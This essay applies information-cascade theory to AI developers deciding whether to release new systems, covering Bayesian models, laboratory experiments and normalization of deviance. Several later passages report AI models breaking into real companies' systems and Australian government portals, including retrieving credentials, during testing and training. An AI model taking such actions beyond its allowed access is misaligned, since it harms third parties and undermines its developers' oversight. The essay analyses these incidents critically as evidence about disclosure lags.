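# How one AI developer's first move changes what its rivals do: information cascades and the "already out there" argument

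## What is an information cascade, and do people form them?

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each actor copies the earlier choices regardless of its own private evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how this can happen. In both models, the actors reason correctly and want only to make the right choice, not to conform. They can still all make the same mistake, even when their combined evidence is more than enough to avoid it.

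Banerjee's opening example has two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, at 51 to 49. A hundred diners arrive one at a time, each with a private tip of equal quality, and each sees where the earlier diners went. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A happens to arrive first, and she goes to A. The second diner infers the first one's tip, which cancels her own, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of every later diner, so all hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

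### The model, one developer at a time

Suppose the queue is made up of AI developers, deciding in turn whether to release a new kind of system. The system is either safe or dangerous, with even odds at the start. Each developer runs one test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time whether the system is safe or dangerous, and the tests err independently. The result is the developer's private signal. Rivals see only whether it releases or holds back. A developer releases when it thinks the system is more likely safe than dangerous. If the evidence is exactly balanced, it follows its own test.

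Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in odds. The odds that a system is safe after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely that evidence is from a safe system as from a dangerous one. A "safe" result is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely from a safe system. So each "safe" result multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each "dangerous" result divides them by 7/3. Opposite results cancel out, so only the difference between the number of "safe" and "dangerous" results affects the final odds.

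| "Safe" results minus "dangerous" results | Odds that the system is safe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.3 : 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 : 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 12.7 : 1 | 93% |
| 4 | 29.6 : 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 69 : 1 | 98.6% |
| 6 | 161 : 1 | 99.4% |

The first developer has only its own test to go on, so it releases if the result is "safe" and holds back if the result is "dangerous". Anyone watching can infer the result from what the developer does.

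Suppose the first developer releases. If the second developer's test also comes back "safe", the net count is two and the second developer releases too. If its test comes back "dangerous", the two results cancel, and it follows its own test and holds back. Its action therefore also reveals its test result.

From the third developer on, a developer's own test no longer affects whether it releases. Suppose the third developer has watched two releases, so it knows of two "safe" results, and its own test reads "dangerous". The chance of that combination is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the system is safe and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is dangerous. The probability of safety is therefore 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), which is 70%, and the third developer releases against its own test. It would also have released on a "safe" result, so the fourth developer can't infer the third's test result from its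 release. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, knowing two earlier "safe" results and its own result. It releases too, and so does everyone after it.

If the first two developers both hold back, a cascade of holding back follows. If one releases and the other holds back, their choices cancel out, and the third developer decides as if it were the first.

### How often the line goes wrong

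If we group the developers in pairs, both tests in a pair are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42, in which case the next pair starts over. A long line almost certainly ends in a cascade, and the probability that it is the wrong one is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. Cascades also start early, with 58% of lines in one after two developers, 82% after four, and nearly 99% after ten.

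A lone developer errs 30% of the time. Watching rivals lowers that rate, but sharing test results could lower it much further. If developers published their results and went with the majority, five of them would err 16% of the time, and 25 would err less than 2% of the time. Developers who decide in turn after watching their rivals do only about as well as five who share results, even if hundreds of developers each run a test, because nearly all of those results never reach anyone else.

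The first developer's choice strongly affects the outcome. If the system is dangerous, the chance that the line ends in general release is 16% before anyone moves. That chance rises to 41% if the first developer's test misleads it and it releases. The second developer's test then has a 30% chance of also being wrong, which makes general release certain, and a 70% chance of being right, which returns the chance of general release to 16%. If the first developer instead holds back, the chance of general release falls below 5%.

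The 16% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that an actor with evenly balanced evidence follows its own signal. Banerjee chose that rule because it minimizes herding. Bikhchandani and his co-authors instead have the actor toss a coin, and they derive the probability of ending in the correct cascade as p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the accuracy of a test. With p = 0.7 that is 75%, so a quarter of long lines end in the wrong cascade. Errors are more common under this rule because the second developer's release may reflect either a "safe" result or a coin toss, and the third developer follows anyway.

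His full model has a continuum of options, only one of which is right, and some people receive no signal. If a share α of people receive a signal and a share β of signals are correct, the probability that nobody ever picks the right option is (1 − α)(1 − β)/(1 − α(1 − β)), however large the population. If half the people receive a signal and 70% of signals are correct, that probability is 18%. If the same people had chosen without seeing each other's choices, a large enough crowd would have been certain to include someone who picked the right option.

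### Small changes that make the copying worse

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research on the subject. Several of the variants it covers are directly relevant to an industry with a few firms and one obvious leader.

If the first developer has a slightly more accurate test than everyone else, 71% against 70%, and decides to release, a second developer with a "dangerous" result will still find that the evidence slightly favours release, and will follow. So will every developer after it. Their decisions all depend on the first test, so they are wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when all the tests were equally accurate. The review calls such an actor a fashion leader. It notes that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which keeps junior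 judges from deferring to senior ones.

Or suppose that testing costs money. After one release, a test by the second developer could only confirm the release or leave the evidence balanced. In both cases releasing is at least as good as holding back, so the second developer releases without paying for a test, however cheap it is. The third developer knows this and does the same, so only one developer ever runs the test.

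Competitive pressure, the loss from waiting while a rival acts, has a similar effect. The review adds to the model a tiny reward for doing what earlier actors did. A second developer whose "dangerous" result exactly cancels the first one's release no longer faces a tie: the reward tips it towards release, and the line again copies the first mover. The reward need not be large enough to overcome any real evidence of danger. It only has to be there at the moment when the evidence balances. In this variant information and competition work together, and an observer who sees only the string of releases could not apportion the blame. (Rewards for being first, as in academic priority, pull the other way. Banerjee finds that they delay herding and do not abolish it unless the prize is large.)

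Whether a cascade forms also depends on what rivals can see. In the basic model, they see every decision to hold back as well as every release. In a 2011 model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, which the review describes, actors see only how many others have adopted and don't know their own place in the queue. A cascade of refusal then cannot start, and in a large population a cascade of adoption is certain to start, whether or not adopting is right. Herrera and Hörner later showed that this result is weaker when actors know roughly how late they are, because someone who arrives late and finds few adopters can guess that many others declined. Releases are public but decisions not to release often aren't, so a model in which actors see only adoptions may fit AI better than the basic one.

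Cascades form partly because the choice is yes-or-no. If actors could adjust their behaviour smoothly to what they know, their actions would reflect each small difference in evidence, and under reasonable conditions no cascade would form. Adding a few intermediate options does not reliably prevent one. In an example from the review, signals are right 70% of the time, and each actor picks a point between 0 and 1 and is penalised by the square of its distance from the truth. If only 0 and 1 are available, the first actor follows its signal, at an expected penalty of 0.3. If 0.5 is also available, the actor picks it whatever its signal, because the expected penalty is only 0.25. Everyone after it does the same, so no one's choice reveals their evidence. With five options, the typical eventual error drops from 0.5 to under 0.2. By analogy, rivals could learn less from a single compromise, such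 as a limited release, than from a plain yes or no, but more from a finely graded series of steps.

### Why a little public information can end a cascade

A cascade is fragile because even thousands of identical decisions can rest on two test results. However many releases occur in a row, the public evidence stays at a net count of two, or 84%. If someone then publishes one "dangerous" result from a test as good as any developer's own, the net count falls to one. The next developer whose own test reads "dangerous" finds the evidence balanced, follows its test and holds back. Private results affect decisions again, and later developers may settle on the opposite choice. In the coin-toss version, the published result can break the cascade even if it is weaker evidence than a private test.

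The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues calculates how often the correct cascade prevails in a line of a thousand people whose signals are 75% accurate. Without any public information, it prevails 81% of the time. Publicly releasing one further signal per thousand people, on average, raises that to 86%, and releasing ten raises it to 98%. As a real-world example, the paper describes a hybrid corn that was introduced to 84 growers in a New Mexico village and yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, but fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. The case is suggestive but not much of a test of the theory, since the farmers learned from eating the corn as well as from watching one another.

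Public evidence can do harm if it comes early. A weak public result released before any developer has moved can push the first developers into agreement sooner, so that their own results never come out. Once a cascade is running, developers' own results are already staying hidden, so the same disclosure can only help.

Fragility distinguishes cascades from other causes of uniform behaviour. When people conform because deviants are punished, or because a choice benefits them more when others make it, each new adopter strengthens the pattern, whereas further adopters do not strengthen a cascade once it has begun. So if developers keep releasing after a credible finding of danger, a pure cascade is a poor explanation, and competitive pressure is a better one.

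There are two catches. The first is that the prediction assumes observers know they are in a cascade. Real observers may count every release as a separate verdict. Ten releases would then look like ten "safe" results, giving odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 when the true odds are 5.4 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues review models of this mistake by Eyster and Rabin and by Bohren, in which people become more confident in a wrong choice as more people make it. The longest-standing herds then become the most stable, and a single contrary test would have little effect on them.

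The other catch is that each actor in the model moves only once, so new information affects only later decisions, not releases already made.

### Unlimited signals and the freedom to wait

The results so far assume a limit on how convincing any one test can be. A 70% test can shift the odds by a factor of at most 7/3, so a net count of two in the public record always outweighs it. Smith and Sørensen, in a 2000 paper that the review describes at length, asked what happens without such a limit, when actors occasionally receive signals of any strength. Even after a long run of releases, some developer will eventually receive evidence strong enough to act differently. The others notice, and developers are certain to settle on the right answer eventually. When signal strength is limited, this guarantee disappears. Either a cascade forms, or actors come so close to ignoring their own signals that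 the effect is much the same.

This guarantee offers limited comfort because wrong decisions can continue for a very long time. For some distributions of signals, the expected wait for the last wrong decision is infinite, and an industry with five or six capable developers does not have an infinite line of decision-makers. The guarantee also fails if signals take any money or effort to acquire, since late movers then stop looking for them. Data couldn't settle whether there is a limit to how strong signals can be, because a world in which decisive evidence is extremely rare looks the same as one in which it never comes.

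The fixed order of moves is harder to defend, because developers choose when to release. Chamley and Gale (1994) studied investors who can wait as long as they like. In their model, some investors receive an opportunity to invest, and more of them receive one when conditions are good, so having an opportunity is mildly good news. Each would like the others to go first, because their choices would show how many had the opportunity. But if everyone waited, there would be nothing to see, and if everyone invested at once, anyone could gain by waiting one period to watch the others. In equilibrium, each investor therefore randomises between investing and waiting. Investment tends to come too late, and when few invest, the others take it as bad news, which can stop investment altogether.

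Other assumptions about timing produce a more abrupt pattern. In a 1997 model by Zhang, which the review also describes, investors differ in how good their information is, and each knows only the quality of their own. The better informed have less to gain by waiting. Everyone waits until the best-informed investor acts, and then all the others follow immediately. An outside observer would see a long delay followed by a rush, though the rush is based on one investor's signal. In both models, inaction conveys information because actors choose when to act, which they can't do in a fixed queue.

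### What a 99% bar does

So far, we have assumed that a developer releases a system whenever it seems more likely to be safe than dangerous. That standard is too low for a system that could do great harm. If the harm from a dangerous release would be 99 times the benefit of a safe one, releasing makes sense only when the probability of safety is above 99%.

That requires odds of 99 to 1. Five net "safe" results give only 69 to 1, so it takes six, which give 161 to 1. A developer with one 70% test can be at most 70% confident that the system is safe, so it holds back even when the test reads "safe". Everyone can work this out, so its holding back reveals nothing about its test result. The second developer therefore has only its own test to go on, and it holds back too. Nobody ever releases, even if the system is perfectly safe and every test in the industry has come back "safe". This is again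 a cascade, one of restraint, and it begins with the first developer. The review describes the commercial equivalent, in which a seller who prices a product above what even a favourable private signal would justify sells nothing.

Developers could break the deadlock by pooling their results. With 25 developers, the combined evidence would meet the 99% threshold about four times in five for a safe system and almost never for a dangerous one. They can't get this evidence by watching one another, because during the deadlock no one acts.

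Raising the bar moderately, to 60%, has a subtler effect. The first developer still releases on a "safe" result. But if it holds back, a second developer with a "safe" result is only 50% confident that the system is safe, so it holds back too, as does everyone after it. General release still takes a lead of two "safe" results. The chance that a dangerous system ends up in general release falls from 16% to 11%, and the chance that a safe one does falls from 84% to 62%. Because both figures fall by the same proportion, general release becomes rarer but is no more trustworthy than before, since it still rests on a net two tests.

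A developer with much better evidence, say six net favourable results from its own independent tests, could start a release cascade under the 99% bar. If the others know it released on that evidence, a second developer with a single "dangerous" result is 98.6% sure that release is safe and waits, while one with a "safe" result follows. After two releases, the third developer releases regardless of its own test result. The copying returns one place further down the line, but now it goes wrong less than 0.3% of the time. Cascades can still form under high standards, but they start later and on stronger evidence, provided the first mover really met the standard.

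Suppose instead that the first developer acted on one weak test and a 50% bar. A rival that requires 99% confidence that a model is safe should not follow. The release is worth one "safe" result, and adding a "safe" result of its own brings the rival only to 84%. A hundred releases by developers with low bars add little more, because every developer after the second copies the earlier ones. The public evidence stays at 84%, and the rival's own "safe" result raises that to 93%. So if developers that profess a high bar quickly follow a release backed by weak evidence, the cascade model does not explain their behaviour. Either their working bar is lower than the one they profess, or something other than information is influencing them.

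### What people do in the laboratory

In the model, people have to infer signals from others' choices, notice when those choices stop revealing signals, and override their own evidence at the right moment. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested whether people do this. The experimenters chose one of two urns out of the subjects' sight. Each subject in turn saw a private draw from it and publicly predicted which urn it was, knowing the earlier predictions but not the draws behind them. Correct predictions earned money. When the first predictions agree, a later subject should follow them even if their own draw suggests the other urn. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early draws were lopsided enough that one should have formed.

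Later experiments kept the urns but changed other conditions. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result, then added versions with majority rule and with payment for conforming to what others reported. Cascades were again substantial. Of these experiments, the conformity version comes closest to competitive pressure, but subjects paid to agree may do so for the money.

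Identical choices do not prove a cascade. Ten people may all predict the same urn because each person's own draw favoured it. Economists call any run of identical behaviour a herd, and reserve "cascade" for when people's own signals no longer affect their choices. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separates the two by measuring subjects' beliefs as well as their choices, and by giving them signals that vary continuously in strength. Nobody can run that procedure on a company after the fact. A string of releases is evidence of a herd, but telling whether it was also a cascade requires test results and records of deliberations that outsiders rarely see.

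The largest body of evidence suggests that people copy each other less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments of this type. This gave him enough decisions to estimate which choice had actually paid better on average in a wide range of situations, without assuming that earlier players had behaved as the theory prescribes. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly abandons their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average player waited until the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others against their own signal was the better choice, most players didn't do it. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculates that players in those situations earned 53% of the possible payoff, little better than guessing.

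Weizsäcker's test estimates the starting odds and the quality of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters told subjects both. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that this can make players look irrational when they are not, and they redo the calculation with the true values. Their objection affects how strong the evidence is that players reason incorrectly, but it gives no reason to think that people copy too much.

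In the example above, a developer whose own test result is "dangerous" after two releases faces odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, that the test is wrong. Under the 2-to-1 rule, the average player would follow the others, but only just. If the tests were 65% accurate, the odds would be 1.9 to 1 and the average player would go by their own result, so a cascade would need a lead of three. Players who go by their own result against these odds are more likely to be wrong, but they help those further back, who get to see another genuine result. If those further back read it correctly, the share of lines that end in the wrong cascade falls from about 22% to 14%. The review describes a model by Bernardo and Welch in which a few overconfident entrepreneurs help everybody behind them in the same way.

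Students guessing at urns may not be representative of people who judge others' moves for a living. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2007) compared market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with a control group of students in the same experiment, over more than 1,500 individual decisions. The professionals were better at telling strong public signals from weak ones, so the pattern of cascades in their groups was quite different. They also behaved the same whether they were playing to win money or to avoid losing it, while the students' behaviour was consistent with the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. However, the 2021 review cites the same experiment as evidence that traders will follow the incorrect actions of others over their own signals.

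### From coloured balls to companies

These experiments show that ordinary people, given clear information and a small reward, infer what others know from others' actions, and that many will override their own evidence as a result. When they err, they usually trust their own evidence too much. The claim that AI developers copy each other blindly needs separate evidence, because it implies that developers behave worse in this respect than students do.

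The experiments are a limited guide to AI developers because the subjects have such clean information. They know how many balls of each colour are in each urn, that everyone draws from the same urn, and that the draws are independent. A developer knows none of the equivalents about a rival's safety tests. In the trading-floor result, professionals stood out for their skill at judging the quality of other people's signals. People who run AI evaluations probably have some of this skill, but they may not be able to use it on a test they have never seen. The subjects also decide alone, in a set order, and most earn nothing extra from agreeing with the person before them, whereas a company decides through committees, chooses when to act and may lose customers by waiting.

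Evidence from outside the laboratory partly fills this gap. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a study of kidney transplants in which patients turned down good organs, despite the high stakes, because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. It also cites a study of free software downloads that tested cascades against several competing explanations and favoured cascades. In both settings, people choose one after another and cannot easily check the quality of what they are offered.

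Of the differences between the experiment and a developer's decision, payoffs are the hardest to overcome. Anderson and Holt paid participants for a correct guess, and participants lost the same amount whichever way they were wrong. They should therefore have chosen whichever urn they thought was more than 50% likely, and a lead of two guesses was enough to start a cascade toward either urn. A developer that considered a dangerous release 99 times worse than a missed opportunity would need to be more than 99% sure that a release was safe, so a single rival's move based on ordinary evidence should not change its decision. How often students joined cascades in the urn experiment is therefore no guide to how often such a developer would.

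## What does a first release tell rivals about safety?

A developer that sees a rival release a new kind of system may reason that a competent company would not have released it without good evidence that it was safe. If months then pass without a disaster, the case for following looks stronger. Either inference can be sound, but its strength depends on who else could have released the system and chose not to, and on how soon anyone would find out if it had done harm. Rivals often don't know either of these things.

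### The first mover is not a random developer

In the basic cascade model, a release by the first developer in line gives rivals as much evidence as one "safe" result from a test that is 70% accurate, which multiplies the odds of safety by about 2.3. A release by a developer picked at random would give them just as much.

Rivals would hear about a first release whichever developer made it, so they learn only that at least one developer has released. Suppose that five developers each run a test that is right 70% of the time, and release the system if the result is "safe", without watching one another. If the system is safe, the probability that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998. If it is dangerous, the probability is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, because five tests give five chances of a misleading result. The likelihood ratio of a release (its probability if the system is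 safe, divided by its probability if the system is dangerous) is therefore only 1.2. A rival that had put the chance of safety at 50% should raise it to 55%. With ten developers the ratio is 1.03, and a release is almost no evidence of safety.

In the unilateralist's curse, many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, so the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. The others then see a decision that most of the group might have opposed.

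If the follower knows what the other four did, the evidence can suggest that the system is dangerous. Suppose all four had the system ready, tested it and refused to release it. One "safe" result and four "dangerous" ones have a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 0.08, which lowers an even chance of safety to 7%. One refusal is enough to offset the evidence from the release, and each further refusal lowers the probability that the system is safe.

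### Not ready or not willing

Outsiders can't tell a developer that has nothing to release from one that has a system and won't release it. The follower has to guess how likely it is that each silent rival had a system to release. The table shows how much that guess affects the conclusion of an observer who starts at even odds and sees one release and four silent developers.

| Chance that each silent developer was ready | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is safe |
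|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.08 | 7% |

The break-even point is about a 42% chance that each of the four silent developers was ready to release. Above it, a lone release is evidence of danger. A follower that is one of the four should leave itself out of the count, because it already knows its own test result. If the other three were each 50% likely to be ready, the release and the three silences cancel almost exactly, and the follower's estimate of safety should barely change from the one based on its own test.

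Refusals can also be uninformative about safety. A developer may hold back because it lacks computing power or because the product doesn't suit its business. One that requires 99% confidence will hold back after a single 70% test whatever the result. The 0.08 figure is therefore an extreme that applies only to holdouts whose tests came out badly.

### A lower bar or a better test

A developer decides whether to release based on what its tests showed and how much risk it will accept, but outsiders see only the decision. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a simple formula for how much risk a firm will accept. If the profit from a safe product is 1 and the cost to the firm itself of an unsafe one is L, a firm that considers only the current period deploys whenever the probability of danger is below 1/(1 + L).

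A firm that would have to pay nine times its profit if its system proved dangerous deploys only when the probability of danger is below 10%. A firm that would pay only a third of its profit deploys whenever that probability is below 75%. If the starting odds are even and a test is right 70% of the time, a "dangerous" result raises the probability of danger to 70%, so the second firm releases whatever the result. Rivals can therefore learn about the firm's exposure to liability from its release, but nothing about whether the system is safe.

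Even a careful firm's release shows only that the gamble was worth taking for that firm. In the model, society bears a harm D that can exceed the firm's liability L, and consumers gain a benefit C on top of the firm's profit. The firm's threshold for release matches the best one for society only if L equals D/(1 + C). If L is lower, the firm will release systems that it correctly judges to be good for itself but that are bad for society as a whole.

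A few developers with low safety standards can make everyone's releases weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a fifth of developers release regardless of their test results, while the rest follow theirs. The likelihood ratio for a release by a randomly chosen developer then drops from 2.3 to 1.7, and that fifth makes a third of all releases. It probably makes more than a third of first releases, since a developer that ignores its tests can also skip them and release sooner.

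A first release would be stronger evidence of safety than an average one if the best-informed developer moved first, as the best-informed investor does in Zhang's model of investors who choose when to act. But Zhang's investors differ only in how good their information is. Developers also differ in their finances, their liability and their views about risk, any of which could lead one to release first. A first mover with a better safety test can show that it was better informed by publishing the test and its results. If it doesn't, rivals have little reason to favor that explanation over the others.

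### When the tests overlap

So far we have assumed that each test is independent of the others, but in practice developers use some of the same outside evaluators. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. The model's task was to get information from a fictional company, but that company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other labs' models, and Sabin lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the other developers whose models had breached security in its tests. The fault lay in the set-up of the tests and affected evidence at four developers at once, though nothing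 suggests that it produced a wrong verdict on any model.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that two developers' tests are effectively the same test. Two "safe" results then make the system 75% likely to be safe, compared with 84% if the tests are independent. If there is a 50% chance that all five developers' tests are effectively the same, five "safe" results make the system 74% likely to be safe, compared with 98.6% if the tests are independent. Five "safe" results are slightly weaker evidence than two because complete agreement among so many tests suggests that they have a common source.

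Models trained on similar data with similar techniques may share a weakness that similar tests all miss. Choi and his co-authors model this as a positive correlation between the risks of rival products, and point out that developers have adapted most leading language systems from a small set of underlying models. The similarity also helps a follower, because it makes a rival's model a better guide to how the follower's own will behave in use.

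### Six quiet months

Suppose rivals think a newly released model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster in any month. The chance that a dangerous model causes no visible disaster in six months is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, while a safe model never causes one. After six months without a disaster, the probability that the model is dangerous is therefore (0.2 × 0.53)/(0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8), or about 12%.

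If the monthly probability is 1%, a dangerous model shows no harm for six months 94% of the time, and the same quiet period only lowers the estimate to 19%. A cautious follower might want the estimate down to 1%, which would take about two and a half quiet years at the higher rate and almost 27 at the lower one. If the harm couldn't appear in the first year, perhaps because a malicious user would need that long to prepare, six quiet months would leave the estimate at exactly 20%.

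The absence of disaster is good evidence only against dangers that would have appeared by now, so a follower that cites a rival's clean record needs to say which dangers it means. Time since release is also only a rough measure of exposure. A model used by a few hundred selected customers for half a year has had far fewer chances to do harm than one open to the public for the same time. The record also depends on the model's safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access, so a rival that releases a similar model with weaker safeguards can't rely on it.

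### How long bad news takes

The calculation also assumes that rivals hear of a disaster as soon as it happens. The 2026 incidents were less serious, but they allow a rough check on this assumption. Gemini's intrusions took place in May. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. The public therefore learned of them 110 to 140 days after they happened.

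The timeline is more exact for an intrusion in Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The most serious case involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach occurred on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, another 29 days later, the company emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs, and staff there first noticed the message almost 36 hours after that. The government announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

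The Australian government's own systems had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's first notice was incomplete, too. In that email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review that found the June Medicare breach began only because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer.

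The earlier calculation can also account for a reporting lag. If bad news takes four months to become public, a rival that has heard nothing for six months knows only about the first two, and at the 10% rate its estimate falls from 20% to 17% instead of 12%. Harms that never become public have a similar effect. If half of them stayed hidden, the rival's estimate after six months should be between 15% and 16%, even without a lag.

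Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In mid-September, an outsider could have seen that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents of this type while Google had not, and concluded that Google's models or tests were safer, even though the intrusions had happened four months earlier.

Two cases can't establish a typical lag, and the lag can't be measured for incidents that nobody has discovered. Both cases occurred in testing, and the Australian one involved an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A catastrophe that killed people would presumably become known much faster, so the delays matter more for the smaller incidents that might warn of one.

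### Near misses that pass for successes

Google did not think its incidents required disclosure. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, the company reasoned that Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped it in the end, so the behaviour was not misalignment, the pursuit of aims a model's makers did not intend. But Gemini had guessed or found its way into three real companies' systems before it stopped, and three stops out of three are weak evidence that the mechanisms are reliable. A model that stopped only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping all three times.

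People tend to judge a decision by its outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck helped avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. After a release, a rival likewise judges another developer's decision by its outcome.

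In further experiments, participants who were told about earlier near misses were more willing to choose the riskier option than those who were not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants might have been updating on the evidence, and concluded that felt risk and calculated risk had diverged. They suggest that felt risk comes from association and calculated risk from applying rules. If developers are similar, a company could keep the same risk figure in its documents while its staff become steadily more relaxed about the risk.

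The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied how people with different levels of expertise decided whether to evacuate a house before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In a later article, Tinsley accepts that bad leadership is sometimes why organisations fail to learn from near misses, but says there are also more basic psychological causes.

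This choice of description can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each month. After six months without a disaster, someone who records only that fact would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 12%. If there was also one near miss in that time, of a kind ten times as common with dangerous models as with safe ones, someone who counts it would put the chance at 57%.

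### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this error built into an organisation's routine when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the boosters. Engineers had seen and documented erosion of the seals on earlier flights. Each flight that came back made the erosion look more acceptable, and eventually the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to delay. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against it because of the cold, but their managers and NASA overruled them. The people involved were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

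Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier successes, organisational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and regulators who lose their independence. On the second, they argue that each time a generation of models is deployed without catastrophe, the industry broadens what it regards as safe for the next, which makes stricter standards harder to defend as capabilities grow.

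Vaughan described a drift within one organisation, driven by experience from its own flights. An industry can drift faster because each developer can count its rivals' uneventful releases as well as its own. Barkett and colleagues note that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. A first mover that gets away with a risky step therefore sets a precedent for companies that never took the risk and may not know how close it came to going wrong.

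The inference from past success to safety is valid but often weak, as the calculations above show, so calling it logically invalid goes too far. NASA's specific mistake was to count the returning flights as clean successes when they were near misses with physical evidence of damage.

The evidence that AI companies are drifting in this way is also limited, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their historical cases (*Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) for the quality of the records, and all three ended in disaster, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. Engineers could inspect *Challenger*'s O-rings, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies are also far more aware of the problem than NASA or Boeing were. Much of what looks like drift could be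 learning, since a company that relaxes a rule may have found it unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues propose telling the two apart by checking whether changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

Their most recent example, the Hugging Face attack, fits the theory only in part. They cite it as proof that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but OpenAI did not treat the attack as normal. The company searched its earlier runs for similar incidents, found the Australian ones and paused some of its work, much as people do after a near miss. Seeing the harm seems to have prompted this response, since the June breach had attracted no attention inside the company for weeks.

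### Waiting for a rival to find out

Releasing a model produces evidence that testing can't, because millions of users will try things no evaluator thought of. So a developer may be sensible to let a rival release first and watch closely. The two-firm model by Choi and his co-authors shows when waiting is worthwhile.

Each firm can release its product now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release. Releasing reveals for certain whether the product is safe, because an unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, after which the firm withdraws it. Testing never raises a false alarm, but it catches an unsafe product only with probability β. The other firm sees what happened to a released product but not the result of a private test. How much it learns about its own product from a rival's release depends on ρ, the correlation between the two products' risks.

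Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a firm's test catches half of unsafe products (β = 0.5), and the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). A clean test lowers a firm's estimate of its own risk to 11%. If the rival's product has proved safe, the estimate falls further, to 5%. If the rival's product has failed, the estimate rises to 43%, despite the clean test. After such a failure, a clean test would bring the estimate back below 20% only if the test caught more than 83% of unsafe products.

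In this model, a firm learns only from the outcome of its rival's release. It learns nothing from the decision to release, because neither firm has private information when it makes that decision.

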